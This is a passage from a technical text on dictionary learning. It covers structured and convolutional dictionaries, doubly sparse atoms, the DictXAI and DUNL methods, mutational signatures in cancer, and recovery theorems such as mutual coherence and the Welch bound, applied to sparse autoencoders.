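For the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 2. The lowest possible sum for three atoms in a plane is 1.5, which occurs when their lines are 60 degrees apart. This spacing also lowers the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms, from 0.8 to 0.5. Codes become less ambiguous, but the atoms may no longer match the data. If the data lie along the original three directions, at least one of the evenly spaced atoms must be off by 15 degrees or more. An atom that is off by 15 degrees misses about 7% of the squared length of its points. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much of this error to accept.

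### Orthogonal blocks and shifted copies

A union of orthogonal bases is a dictionary $D=[D_1\,D_2\cdots D_k]$ in which each block satisfies $D_i^\top D_i=I$. Atoms in the same block are at right angles, so for one block at a time the ℓ1 problem has an exact solution:

$$z_i\leftarrow S_\lambda\Big(x-\text{contributions of the other blocks, multiplied by } D_i^\top\Big).$$

The coding algorithm cycles through the blocks. To update a block's atoms, one takes the part of the data that the other blocks leave unexplained, multiplies it by $Z_i^\top$, computes the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$ of the product, and sets $D_i=UV^\top$.

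The three atoms in the plane need a fourth, (−0.8, 0.6), to complete the second basis and form such a dictionary, even if the data contain nothing in that direction. With this atom and $\lambda=0.2$, the algorithm finds the code for the point (3, 4) in one round if it starts from the second basis, but takes about sixty if it starts from the first. In their survey of dictionary design, Rubinstein and colleagues judge the structure restrictive and report that it performs worse in practice than more flexible ones. The structure also doesn't make multiplication by $D$ faster, because each block is still an ordinary full matrix.

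Shift invariance is a better bargain for many signals. Olshausen and Field's algorithm had to learn an edge separately for each place in the patch where it might occur. A convolutional dictionary learns a short pattern once, called a kernel, and lets it appear anywhere:

$$x\approx\sum_k h_k * z_k .$$

Each code $z_k$ is now as long as the signal, and its non-zero entries record where kernel $h_k$ starts and how strongly. For example, if the kernel (1, 2, 1) starts at position 2 with strength 3 and at position 4 with strength 1, the two copies overlap and add up to (0, 3, 6, 4, 2, 1, 0). The dictionary stores only the kernel's three numbers instead of a separate atom for every position, and the same kernel works on signals of any length.

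In exchange, every occurrence must have the same shape. Neighbouring copies are also similar: shifting (1, 2, 1) by one step gives a cosine of 0.67, so noise can easily shift an event's detected position slightly. The survey describes a more extreme way of sharing numbers, the signature dictionary, in which every small block of one trained image is an atom. An image of $M$ by $M$ pixels, wrapped around at its borders, holds $M^2$ atoms with only one free number per atom.

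### Atoms that are themselves sparse

K-SVD atoms trained on photographs look surprisingly regular, although nothing in the algorithm requires it. Rubinstein and colleagues took this as a sign that the atoms might be simple combinations of something more basic. Their dictionary takes the mixed form mentioned earlier, an analytic dictionary multiplied by a sparse matrix:

$$D=\Phi A,\qquad \|a_j\|_0\le p,\qquad \|\Phi a_j\|_2=1,$$

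where $\Phi$ is the analytic base dictionary, such as a set of cosine waves, and each atom is a sum of at most $p$ base atoms. The codes are sparse as well, which makes the scheme doubly sparse.

Their training algorithm, Sparse K-SVD, changes only the atom update. For atom $j$, it starts from the same error matrix as K-SVD, here called $E$, and then works as follows:

1. Scale the atom's current coefficients to length 1 and call them $g$.
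2. Compute $Eg$, a single vector as long as one data point.
3. Find a sparse code $a$ for $Eg$ over $\Phi$, using at most $p$ base atoms.
4. Rescale $a$ so that $\Phi a$ has length 1, and set the new coefficients to $E^\top\Phi a$.

The second step saves most of the computation by sparse coding the single vector $Eg$ instead of fitting $\Phi a g^\top$ to the whole matrix $E$, which is as large as the dataset. When $g$ has length 1, $\|E-\Phi a g^\top\|_F^2$ and $\|Eg-\Phi a\|_2^2$ differ only by an amount that does not depend on $a$, so the same $a$ is best for both.

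The storage estimates below are for the dictionaries in the experiments and assume 4 bytes for each value and 2 bytes to record which base atom it belongs to. The base dictionary comes from a formula, so it needs almost no storage.

| Data | Dictionary size | $p$ | Values, free | Values, doubly sparse | Storage, free | Storage, doubly sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 patches | 64 × 100 | 6 | 6,400 | 600 | 25.6 kB | 3.6 kB |
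| 8×8×8 blocks | 512 × 1,000 | 16 | 512,000 | 16,000 | 2,048 kB | 96 kB |

Having fewer free numbers also reduces overfitting. Rubinstein and colleagues trained both kinds of dictionary on 10,000 to 80,000 noisy blocks from a CT scan of a head and tested them on 20,000 clean blocks. The free dictionary fitted its training blocks with fewer atoms but did worse on the new ones. With $p=8$, the sparse dictionary began to fall behind as the training set grew, because its atoms were too simple to benefit from the extra data. With $p=16$ or 24, it kept improving and stayed ahead of the free dictionary. Rubinstein and colleagues concede that the free dictionary might overtake it with enough data, though training on that much was impractical at the time.

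They also removed noise from the scan and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better). In three dimensions with strong noise (a standard deviation of 50 on a scale of 255), the fixed cosine dictionary reached 32.79, the free dictionary 33.08 and the sparse one 33.56. The free dictionary took 1 hour 40 minutes and the sparse one 6 minutes. When they processed each slice separately with weaker noise, the free dictionary did better, at 36.08 against 35.81 for the sparse one. As one might expect, the constraint helped most when the atoms had many entries and the data were noisy, and slightly reduced quality when the atoms were small and there was enough data to fit the free dictionary.

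### Learned atoms, formulas and reference samples

Sparse K-SVD learns its atoms, although it builds them from components defined by a formula. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) compares learned atoms with two alternatives that fix the atoms completely.

| Atoms | Their example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
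|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 800 atoms from handwritten digits | Close fit with few atoms | No formula for what an atom means; needs plenty of data |
| From a formula | 10,001 small wave patterns | Every atom has named parameters | Many more atoms for a worse fit |
| Reference samples | 1,104 measured spectra of pure microbes | Every atom is a known thing | Cannot represent what the library lacks |

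Their formula atoms for images are Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out away from a centre:

$$d(p,q)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{p'^2+q'^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\nu\,p'}{\sigma}\Big).$$

Here $p'$ and $q'$ are the pixel's coordinates measured from the centre and rotated by the atom's orientation, $\sigma$ is the atom's size, and $\nu$ is fixed at 0.4. Twenty orientations, twenty sizes and twenty-five centres give 10,000 atoms, and one uniform grey atom makes 10,001. On 1,000 test digits, these atoms had a mean squared error of 0.032, nearly twice the 0.017 of the 800 learned atoms. But Gabor atoms, unlike learned pen strokes, have parameters such as orientation and size, so one can sort them by these and plot which ones matter.

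The number of formula atoms also multiplies with each new parameter. Schnake and colleagues list this problem, which gets worse in higher dimensions, among the main limits of their approach. A mixed dictionary might help, with known atoms for what people understand and a few learned atoms for the rest, but they only propose this.

### Explaining a separate model

Schnake and colleagues use these dictionaries to explain the predictions of an existing model $f$, which can be of any kind and need not contain a dictionary. Their method, DictXAI, has three steps. It first finds an ℓ1 sparse code for the input. It then adds the leftover error as one extra atom, so that the atoms sum to the exact input and the model's prediction doesn't change. Finally, it divides the prediction among the atoms. The simplest way to do this is to remove each atom in turn:

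$$R_j=f(x)-f(x-z_jd_j).$$

For the point (3, 4), ISTA found the code (0, 0, 4.8), which leaves an error of (0.12, 0.16). Suppose the model adds the two entries and returns 7. Removing the third atom lowers the output by 6.72, and the leftover atom, which holds the error, accounts for the other 0.28. With a nonlinear model, these differences need not add up to the output, so the method can also use layer-wise relevance propagation. This divides the output among the input's entries, then divides each entry's share among the atoms in proportion to what they contribute to that entry. These shares add up to the output. If the leftover atom received a large share, the dictionary would be missing something the model relies on.

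Two experiments show what this approach can find. In the first, Schnake and colleagues put a watermark on every "6" in a training set of handwritten digits, so that networks learned to recognise the mark instead of the digit. They trained 400 atoms on the contaminated images, removed those that overlapped most with the watermark, and retrained the networks on the cleaned images. For three kinds of watermark, accuracy came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of networks retrained on images without any watermark. Removing pixels, patches or wavelets instead of atoms worked less well. The test was generous because every method was given a mask showing where the watermark was, and the figures are for the best number of atoms to remove. The experiment shows that learned atoms can cleanly separate a watermark from a digit, but it does not show that a user would have noticed the watermark.

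The second experiment is better evidence. A convolutional network classified heart recordings as having narrow or wide QRS complexes (the sharp spike in each heartbeat) with 95% accuracy. An ordinary heatmap showed only that the network used the spikes. The dictionary had 300,000 atoms generated from formulas, and the atoms for the spikes had width as a named parameter. It showed that the network mainly detected wide complexes and classified a recording as "narrow" when it detected none. If so, moderate noise should hide wide complexes and shift the classifications towards "narrow". Schnake and colleagues added noise and found this shift, although very strong noise reversed it. Such an error would be dangerous in a clinic, because a poor recording would look like a healthy heart.

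Because the atoms belong to the input, researchers can use one dictionary to compare models with entirely different architectures. For the same reason, the dictionary can't show how a model combines the patterns inside its layers. The method also needs inputs of a fixed size, so it doesn't yet work on raw text.

### Kernels for the responses of neurons

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with recordings from the brain, where one neuron's activity may mix responses to several events. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, built a convolutional dictionary into an unrolled network for this purpose, called DUNL. The 2024 preprint of their paper models a neuron's expected activity as

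$$\mu=g\Big(\sum_k h_k * z_k+a\Big),$$

where $a$ is the background activity and $g$ adapts the model to the type of data, such as counts of spikes. The encoder's weights are the kernels themselves, so training the network directly trains the kernels. Each non-zero coefficient is the strength of one neuron's response to one event in one trial.

The main test used 40 dopamine neurons from mice that received rewards of 0.1 to 20 microlitres, sometimes after an odour that signalled them. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons respond to a reward twice in quick succession, first to its salience (that something noticeable happened) and then to its value. Tolooshams and colleagues learned three non-negative kernels that all the neurons shared, one for the odour and two for the reward. They gave the network the event times but not the reward sizes.

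One reward kernel had nearly the same strength for every reward size, while the other grew stronger as reward size increased. The second kernel's coefficients also tracked reward size better than the usual measure, the average firing rate over 600 milliseconds. This difference was clear for unexpected rewards (p = 0.00006) but borderline for expected ones (p = 0.05). The number of reward kernels was set at two in advance, so it is not a finding. The split between a kernel that depends on size and one that doesn't is more informative, because the constraints didn't require it. The split also persisted with kernels learned separately for each neuron and with less than 8% of the data.

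The split was less clean in a second dataset, which recorded 56 dopamine neurons using calcium fluorescence, a slower signal. The designers had to change the constraints for these data, using separate kernels for rises and falls in value and a penalty that discouraged both from being active in the same trial. Only the sum of all the reward coefficients tracked reward size better than a simple average. The designers think the slow signal from the odour masked the salience response, which is plausible.

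DUNL can also work without event times if the signal is strong. In recordings from rats whose whiskers moved 16 times per trial, it had to find the events and learn the kernel at the same time. Requiring events to coincide across neurons made detection more reliable. DUNL fit the data with an $R^2$ of 0.16, compared with 0.11 for a standard regression model that was given the event times. The regression model reached 0.15 when its response strength could vary between events.

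Here the designer mainly gives up flexibility in the response's shape. A neuron whose response becomes slower as well as stronger needs a second kernel, which a reader might mistake for a second signal. Ba (2025) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that a person still has to label the components, and that it remains open whether they are the true ones.

### Mutational signatures in cancer

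The labels are better supported in cancer genetics, where researchers have used non-negative atoms on a very large scale. Tumours accumulate mutations from several causes, each of which favours certain changes to the DNA. There are six basic types of single-letter substitution and four possible letters on each side of the changed one, which gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 types. *HSPG2 Mutation Association with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Outcome in Melanoma* sets out this calculation. Each tumour is a column of 96 counts, and NMF approximates the matrix of all tumours as a non-negative dictionary multiplied by non-negative codes.

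An atom, here called a mutational signature, gives the share of each mutation type that one process produces. The coefficient is the number of mutations the process contributed to a tumour. Suppose there are only three mutation types, and one process produces them in proportions of 80%, 10% and 10%, while another produces them in proportions of 20%, 70% and 10%. A tumour with 1,000 mutations from the first process and 2,000 from the second has counts of 1,200, 1,500 and 300. A non-negativity constraint does little harm here because no process contributes a negative number of mutations.

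The first large analysis of mutational signatures covered 7,042 cancers and found 21 signatures, according to *Mutational Signatures in Gastric Cancer and Their Clinical Implications*. *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer* (Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues, 2020) analysed 84.7 million mutations from 4,645 whole genomes and 19,184 exomes (the parts of the genome that encode proteins) and found 49 signatures of single-letter substitutions.

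Researchers identified the causes by comparing the atoms with outside evidence. *Mutational signatures* reports that one atom matched the mutations that ultraviolet light causes in experiments. Tumours with this signature also had many CC-to-TT double substitutions and more mutations on one DNA strand than the other, both consistent with known ultraviolet damage. Another atom consisted mostly of C-to-A changes and matched the effects of benzo[a]pyrene, a carcinogen in tobacco smoke. The atom was much stronger in smokers than in non-smokers, for both lung cancer and tumours of the head and neck.

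The 96 counts contain no information about strands, double substitutions or smoking, so these tests could have contradicted the labels. That makes the labels much better supported than ones a person chose by looking at an atom's most active examples. Still, many of the 49 signatures have no known cause. The list also depends on the method. *Learning mutational signatures and their multidimensional genomic properties with TensorSignatures* used a different factorisation on 2,778 genomes and found 20 signatures, 14 of which resembled signatures from a standard method. The standard method had found 22, including two that were probably sequencing errors.

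### Constraints on ordinary networks

Designers constrain ordinary networks too, but these constraints usually apply to the network's overall behavior. Convolutional layers make it respond similarly to a pattern wherever it appears. A final sigmoid keeps the output between 0 and 1. If every weight is non-negative and the activation functions never decrease, raising an input can never lower the output.

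None of these constraints determines what a hidden unit means. The heart-recording network was convolutional and could only output scores for two classes, but discovering that it detected wide complexes still required an external dictionary. A designer can give a hidden unit a meaning by training it on labelled examples of a concept, but this requires labels for each concept and doesn't stop other units from encoding the same concept.

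Learning a dictionary from a network's activations restores only some of the control that a designer has over atoms for raw data. The designer can still fix the atoms' lengths, keep the codes non-negative, penalise overlap, or arrange the atoms in groups or nested sets. Formulas and reference samples are much harder to use, because the designer must know beforehand what the patterns look like, as cardiologists do with heartbeats. Nobody has a formula for how a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge is represented in the residual stream.

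## What can be proved about a dictionary

The atoms for a language model's activations have to be learned, so it would help to have a proof that training finds the right ones. Researchers have proved several theorems of this kind, all of which assume that the data are sparse combinations of a fixed set of atoms. The simplest theorems also assume that the atoms are known, so only the codes have to be found.

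### When a code is the sparsest one possible

For atoms of length 1, the mutual coherence mentioned earlier is

$$\mu=\max_{i\ne j}|d_i^\top d_j|.$$

It is 0 if all the atoms are at right angles, and 1 if two of them are identical or opposite. If a code has fewer than $(1+1/\mu)/2$ active atoms, every other code for the same point has more. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two different codes $z$ and $z'$ rebuild the same point exactly. Their difference $v=z-z'$ then satisfies $Dv=0$.
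2. Let $s$ be the number of non-zero entries in $v$, and let $v_j$ be the largest of them in absolute value. Taking the inner product of $Dv=0$ with atom $d_j$ gives $v_j=-\sum_{i\ne j}(d_j^\top d_i)\,v_i$.
3. The sum has $s-1$ non-zero entries of $v$ in it, and each term is at most $\mu|v_j|$ in size. So $|v_j|\le(s-1)\mu|v_j|$, which means that $s\ge1+1/\mu$.
4. The two codes together have at least $s$ active atoms. If one of them has fewer than half of $1+1/\mu$, the other must have more than half.

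For example, suppose a dictionary contains the four coordinate axes in four dimensions and the atoms (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. Here $\mu=0.5$ and the limit is 1.5, so the theorem covers codes with one active atom. It could not cover codes with two active atoms, because (1, 1, 0, 0) is both the sum of the first two axes and the sum of the first two added atoms.

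The same limit also guarantees that both OMP and basis pursuit find the sparsest code. Basis pursuit chooses the code with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that rebuild the point. In the earlier example where OMP made a bad first choice, the coherence was 2/3 and the limit was 1.25, so the guarantee didn't cover the correct code, which had two atoms.

### Noise and restricted isometry

Real data contain noise, so the reconstruction should only come close to the point. Papyan, Romano and colleagues, in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations*, give a standard result for this case. Suppose the noise has length at most $\varepsilon$ and the true code $z$ has $k<(1+1/\mu)/4$ active atoms. If basis pursuit accepts any reconstruction within $\varepsilon$ of the noisy point, its code $\hat z$ satisfies

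$$\|\hat z-z\|_2^2\le\frac{4\varepsilon^2}{1-\mu(4k-1)}.$$

With $\mu=0.01$ and 10 active atoms, the error in the code is at most 2.6 times the noise. With 25 active atoms, the most the theorem allows, it can be up to 20 times the noise.

Coherence depends only on the worst pair of atoms. The restricted isometry property describes larger groups. The constant $\delta_k$ is the smallest number for which

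$$(1-\delta_k)\|z\|_2^2\le\|Dz\|_2^2\le(1+\delta_k)\|z\|_2^2$$

for every code with at most $k$ active atoms. Perpendicular atoms would preserve the length of the code exactly, so a small $\delta_k$ means that any $k$ atoms are close to perpendicular.

This property makes codes stable under noise as well as unique. Suppose two codes, each with $k$ active atoms, both reconstruct a noisy point to within $\varepsilon$. Their reconstructions differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the difference between the codes has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. The codes therefore differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}$, which is about $2.8\varepsilon$ when $\delta_{2k}=0.5$.

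A unique code is of little use unless it is also stable under noise. If two atoms are one degree apart, a point on the first has only one code with a single active atom, but noise of less than 2% of the point's length can move it onto the second atom and change the code completely.

Low coherence ensures restricted isometry, since $\delta_k\le(k-1)\mu$, but the property can also hold when coherence is too high for this bound to prove it. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, cite the standard result that, for random dictionaries, the number of dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to $k\log(p/k)$, where $p$ is the number of atoms. Proofs based on coherence require it to grow roughly as $k^2$.

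Restricted isometry is very hard to check because, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it requires testing every combination of atoms. Comparing two codes with 32 active atoms each, from a dictionary of 16,384, requires testing groups of 64 atoms, and there are more than $10^{180}$ such groups. They rely on a weaker condition that involves only the combinations an SAE actually uses.

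### The limit for language-model dictionaries

Coherence is easy to compute, but an overcomplete dictionary cannot make it arbitrarily small. Let $G=D^\top D$ be the matrix of inner products between $p$ atoms in $n$ dimensions. Its eigenvalues add up to $p$, and at most $n$ of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least $p^2/n$. This is also a lower limit on the sum of the squared entries of $G$. The diagonal entries contribute $p$, which leaves at least $p^2/n-p$ for the $p(p-1)$ entries off the diagonal. The largest of these is at least as large as the average, so

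$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{p-n}{n(p-1)}}.$$

This is the Welch bound. For three atoms in a plane it gives 0.5, the value that evenly spaced atoms reach.

By the Welch bound, any dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.035. The uniqueness theorem therefore covers at most 14 active atoms, and the noisy version at most 7, however the dictionary is trained. SAEs normally use more active atoms than that. O'Neill and colleagues' SAE for GPT-2 Small had almost exactly this size and about 36 active atoms per token, and Nelson and colleagues used 40 with a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions.

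The theorem covers the worst possible point and combination of atoms, and most points are easier, so this doesn't show that the codes are wrong. In almost every dictionary of this size, any 768 atoms are linearly independent, which means that two different codes with up to 384 active atoms each can't reconstruct exactly the same point. Without noise, codes are therefore unique far beyond 14 active atoms, and the main doubt is about their stability.

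An experiment by Nelson and colleagues shows how pessimistic the coherence bound can be. They generated 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions and combined 40 at a time. Such atoms typically have a coherence of about 0.19, so the uniqueness theorem covers at most 3 active atoms. They then trained several SAEs from different starting points. In the variant whose encoder takes five steps, pairs of runs chose nearly the same active atoms (an overlap of 0.997, measured as intersection over union), and the reconstruction error was close to zero. Independent runs would be unlikely to agree this well on the wrong codes. An ordinary TopK SAE reached an overlap of only 0.11 on the same data, so not every method recovers the codes.

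Trained dictionaries can have much higher coherence than random ones. SAEs usually forbid negative coefficients, so they often learn both an atom and its near-opposite, which pushes $\mu$ towards 1. Nelson and colleagues treat this as an obstacle to identifiability, because the classical theorems then cover very little. But the sign constraint removes some of the ambiguity, since an SAE cannot replace a coefficient of 3 on an atom with −3 on its opposite. Near-duplicates, which Valentin and colleagues found in their K-SVD dictionaries, are a more serious problem because the sign constraint doesn't help tell them apart.

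### Recovering the atoms from data

When the atoms are also unknown, the data cannot determine their order, sign or scale, because matching changes to the coefficients leave the data unchanged. A dictionary is identifiable if these are the only ambiguities.

Hillar and Sommer prove that the true dictionary is identifiable if it meets a weak requirement called the spark condition, which is that two different codes with at most $k$ active atoms never rebuild the same point. Given enough varied data, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every point with at most $k$ atoms must then be the true one, whichever algorithm found it.

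An example with three atoms in three dimensions shows why this is plausible. Each data point combines two atoms, so the points lie on three planes, one for each pair of atoms. Any two of these planes meet along the line through the atom they share. If another dictionary also rebuilds all the points with two atoms each, its pairs of atoms must produce the same planes, and so the same lines.

The difficulty is the amount of data. With randomly drawn codes, the proof uses $k+1$ points for every possible combination of $k$ atoms, which is 9 points in this small example, about 20 million for 100 atoms used 4 at a time, and about $10^{101}$ for 16,384 atoms used 32 at a time. The theorem also requires the sparsity budget to match the true codes. In the TopK experiment where reconstruction improved while features disappeared, the SAEs used more atoms per point than the true codes did, so the result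 is consistent with the theorem.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes several of these conditions. Its result allows for noise and for a dictionary with too many atoms. Some of the true atoms can be recovered even if the spark condition fails, and the data need only contain a polynomial number of the possible combinations.

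Random codes reduce the amount of data needed much further. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) prove that about $n\log n$ points are enough to determine the atoms if the dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions and the data has no noise. When the codes are very sparse, fewer points are not enough, because some atoms would probably never appear in the data.

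Spielman and colleagues base their proof on the rows of the code matrix $Z$, each of which holds one atom's coefficients across the whole dataset. If each atom is active in a random 10% of the points, a mixture of two rows is non-zero in about 19% of them. The original rows are therefore the sparsest combinations of the rows of the data matrix, and the authors' algorithm searches for them by linear programming. In $n$ dimensions, it provably works in polynomial time with up to about $\sqrt n$ active atoms per point, given about $n^2\log^2n$ points. For 768 dimensions, ignoring constants, that means 28 active atoms and 26 million points, which is practical. But the method does not apply to overcomplete dictionaries, which superposition requires.

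In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) prove that the ℓ1 objective used in practice has, with high probability, a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even when the dictionary is overcomplete and the data are noisy. Without noise, the distance shrinks to zero as the penalty $\lambda$ does. The result still holds if some of the data are outliers unrelated to the dictionary, provided their total energy is small compared with the number of normal points. The theorem does not show that training will reach this minimum from an arbitrary starting point.

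| Result | Dictionary | Noise | Data points needed | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Can be overcomplete | None | $k+1$ for each combination of atoms | Only one dictionary fits |
| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | $n$ atoms in $n$ dimensions | None | About $n\log n$ | Only one dictionary fits |
| Spielman and colleagues, algorithm | $n$ atoms in $n$ dimensions | None | About $n^2\log^2n$ | A polynomial-time algorithm finds it |
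| Gribonval and colleagues | Overcomplete, with little overlap | Small, plus outliers | About $np^3$ | A local minimum lies nearby |

The theorem of Gribonval and colleagues is the closest to how SAEs work, but a typical SAE is far from meeting its conditions. For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, $np^3$ is about 3 quadrillion points. The theorem also requires that, for any atom, the $k$ largest overlaps with other atoms add up to at most 1/4, which the Welch bound makes impossible for more than 7 active atoms. A further condition limits the average overlap, and with its stated constant of 84, a dictionary of this size fails even for $k=1$. A dictionary of 256 atoms for patches of 8 by 8 pixels also fails for $k=1$, although people use that size successfully. The constants are evidently very loose, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the requirements grow than for judging a particular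 dictionary.

The assumptions about the codes are harder to dismiss as loose constants. Gribonval and colleagues assume that every combination of $k$ atoms is equally likely, but concepts in text tend to occur together, as "San Francisco" does with "Golden Gate Bridge". They also assume that the signs of different active coefficients are uncorrelated, and Spielman and colleagues assume that positive and negative values are equally likely. SAE codes are usually non-negative, which violates both assumptions. All of these theorems also assume that a true dictionary exists. If language models represent some concepts in other ways, such as by arranging the days of the week in a circle, there is no true set of atoms to recover, and even the best solution can split one concept across several atoms.

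Polynomial-time algorithms exist for overcomplete dictionaries. Gribonval and colleagues list several that first cluster the data to get a good starting dictionary, but as of 2014 nobody had tested them on practical problems.

### A deep network as a series of pursuits

Papyan and colleagues try to extend this theory to deep convolutional networks. They model an image as a sparse combination of atoms, $x=D_1z_1$. The code $z_1$ is itself a sparse combination of atoms from a second convolutional dictionary, $z_1=D_2z_2$, and so on through further layers. In their three-layer example for handwritten digits, one digit can be built from 209 small edges and blobs in the first layer, 47 longer curves in the first two layers combined, or 10 large pieces of digits in all three.

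The crudest way to find these codes is thresholding, which takes inner products with the atoms and discards the small ones. If the codes are non-negative, two layers of thresholding give

$$\hat z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(D_1^\top x-\theta_1),\qquad \hat z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(D_2^\top\hat z_1-\theta_2).$$

This is also the forward pass of a convolutional network with weights $D_i^\top$ and biases $-\theta_i$. A theorem about the pursuit therefore applies to the network if the data come from the model and the network has the right weights.

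The classical limits are too strict to be useful for convolutional dictionaries because they count active atoms across the whole signal. Two kernels of length 200 have a coherence of at least 0.035, which allows at most seven events in a recording of any length. Papyan and colleagues instead count only the atoms that overlap a short window. For basis pursuit, the limit becomes $(1+1/\mu)/3$ for each window, which is 9 in this example. The limit is much lower for smooth kernels. The kernel (1, 2, 1) has a coherence of 0.67 with its own shifted copy, which puts the limit below 1, so the theorem doesn't cover even a single event.

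For thresholding without noise, the limit in the first layer is

$$k<\frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\cdot\frac{|z|_{\min}}{|z|_{\max}}\right),$$

where the fraction compares the smallest and largest active coefficients. With $\mu=0.1$, it allows 5 active atoms per window if all the coefficients are equal in size, but only 1 if the smallest is a fifth of the largest. A strong atom can produce a larger false reading than a weak atom's true one, so this is a real weakness of thresholding. Errors also grow from layer to layer, and they appear even if the image has no noise.

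Replacing each threshold with basis pursuit removes the dependence on the coefficients' sizes and makes recovery exact when there is no noise. With noise, the error bound still grows by a factor of at least 7.5 per layer, or more than 500 million over ten layers. If each layer ran basis pursuit with 50 steps of ISTA, a ten-layer model would become a 500-layer network in which each group of 50 layers shares its weights.

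There is no particular reason to expect trained networks to satisfy the assumptions. Any ReLU layer has the form of a thresholding pursuit, whatever its weights are, so the matching formulas are not evidence that it computes a sparse code. One would also have to show that the layer's output rebuilds its input through the transposed weights, which ordinary training doesn't require. The sparse coding model also needs $z_1=D_2z_2$ to be sparse. In practice this means that the atoms in $D_2$ must be sparse, but training a classifier doesn't normally set most of its weights to zero.

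Papyan and colleagues acknowledge that labels play no part in their theory beyond the assumption that a linear classifier can predict them from the true codes. They also leave out how the network learns, how well it generalises, and common components such as pooling and batch normalisation. Their theorems describe a possible network that would work for understandable reasons. Showing that a given trained network works this way requires separate evidence.

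### Unrolled networks that learn their dictionary

Unrolled networks are a better match for the theory because their designers build the pursuit into the architecture. Tolooshams and Ba (2021), in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, analyse a network whose encoder consists of ISTA steps and whose decoder multiplies the code by the same dictionary. They prove that backpropagation can recover the true atoms, under the following main assumptions:

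- The true atoms overlap little, and their number is at most a fixed multiple of the number of dimensions.
- Each code has a random set of active atoms, with coefficients that average zero and are never too close to zero.
- Each atom in the starting dictionary is already close to the corresponding true atom.

Under these conditions, a single encoder step identifies the correct active atoms and their signs with high probability, and suitable thresholds preserve them in later steps. This is compatible with O'Neill and colleagues' proof that a one-step encoder always leaves a gap, because finding which atoms are active is easier than finding their exact coefficients, and the random model excludes the hardest inputs.

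The choice of threshold also affects the atoms. ISTA's shrinkage leaves part of each active atom's contribution in the residual, so the gradient can move atoms that were already correct. Tolooshams and Ba prove that with a fixed threshold, training is guaranteed to reach only a neighbourhood of the true dictionary. If the threshold decreases from step to step in the right way, the shrinkage disappears and each update brings the atoms closer to the true ones. In their test with 1,500 atoms in 1,000 dimensions and 20 active at a time, the network with a decreasing threshold converged to the true dictionary, while the one with a fixed threshold stopped short of it.

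They also compare two ways of computing the gradient: treating the codes as fixed and updating the dictionary only through the decoder, or backpropagating through the pursuit steps as well. They prove a better bound for the second approach when the loss contains only the reconstruction error. Including the ℓ1 penalty in the loss adds a bias that remains even when the dictionary is correct.

The hardest assumption to meet is that training starts close to the true atoms. The permitted distance from each one shrinks as $1/\log p$. Ignoring constants, that is about 8 degrees for 1,500 atoms, while a random starting atom is almost at right angles to the true one. Methods exist for finding a close enough start from the data, but most people begin with random weights, as Tolooshams and Ba did when they trained networks to remove noise from photographs. Backpropagating the reconstruction error through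 the whole network still worked better than updating through the decoder alone, at 25.63 against 25.25 decibels. This suggests that the full gradient's advantage extends beyond the theorem, but it doesn't show that the network recovered the true atoms, because nobody knows what those are for a photograph.

The sparsity condition is also strict. Ignoring constants again, it allows about 4 active atoms in 768 dimensions. The proof doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, because an SAE has a separate encoder matrix, whereas this network computes its encoder from the dictionary.

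### What is provable about ordinary deep networks

Ordinary networks have theorems too, but most concern the function that the whole network computes. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Papyan and colleagues mention several other results, for example that common architectures tend to preserve distances between inputs and that, in some cases, local minima of the training loss are also global minima. Some of these results also need strong assumptions, such as random weights or very wide layers.

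Other guarantees hold for any trained network and require no assumptions about the data. A weight matrix can lengthen a vector by at most its largest singular value, and ReLU never increases the distance between two points. If a network has two weight matrices with largest singular values of 3 and 2, changing its input by a vector of length $\varepsilon$ changes its output by at most $6\varepsilon$. Anyone with the weights can compute this bound, but checking restricted isometry is infeasible for a large dictionary. For deep networks, though, the bound is often far too loose to be useful.

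Guarantees of this kind do not show what individual units represent. In the linear layer that measured how dog-like and how red a picture was, rotating the units made both unreadable. The rotation leaves the singular values unchanged, so the bound is the same for the readable and unreadable versions.

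## What explicit atoms cost in image restoration

The theorems do not establish how well a dictionary performs a practical task compared with an ordinary network. Image denoising, which means removing random noise from a picture, is a good test because researchers have tried both approaches on the same photographs. Elad, Kawar and Vaksman (2023), in *Image Denoising*, count nearly 30,000 papers on the subject. They explain that denoising is the simplest case of recovering an image from an imperfect measurement, so researchers usually test new image-processing ideas on it first.

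In the standard test, researchers add Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ to clean photographs, run the denoiser, and compare its output with the originals. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared error}},$$

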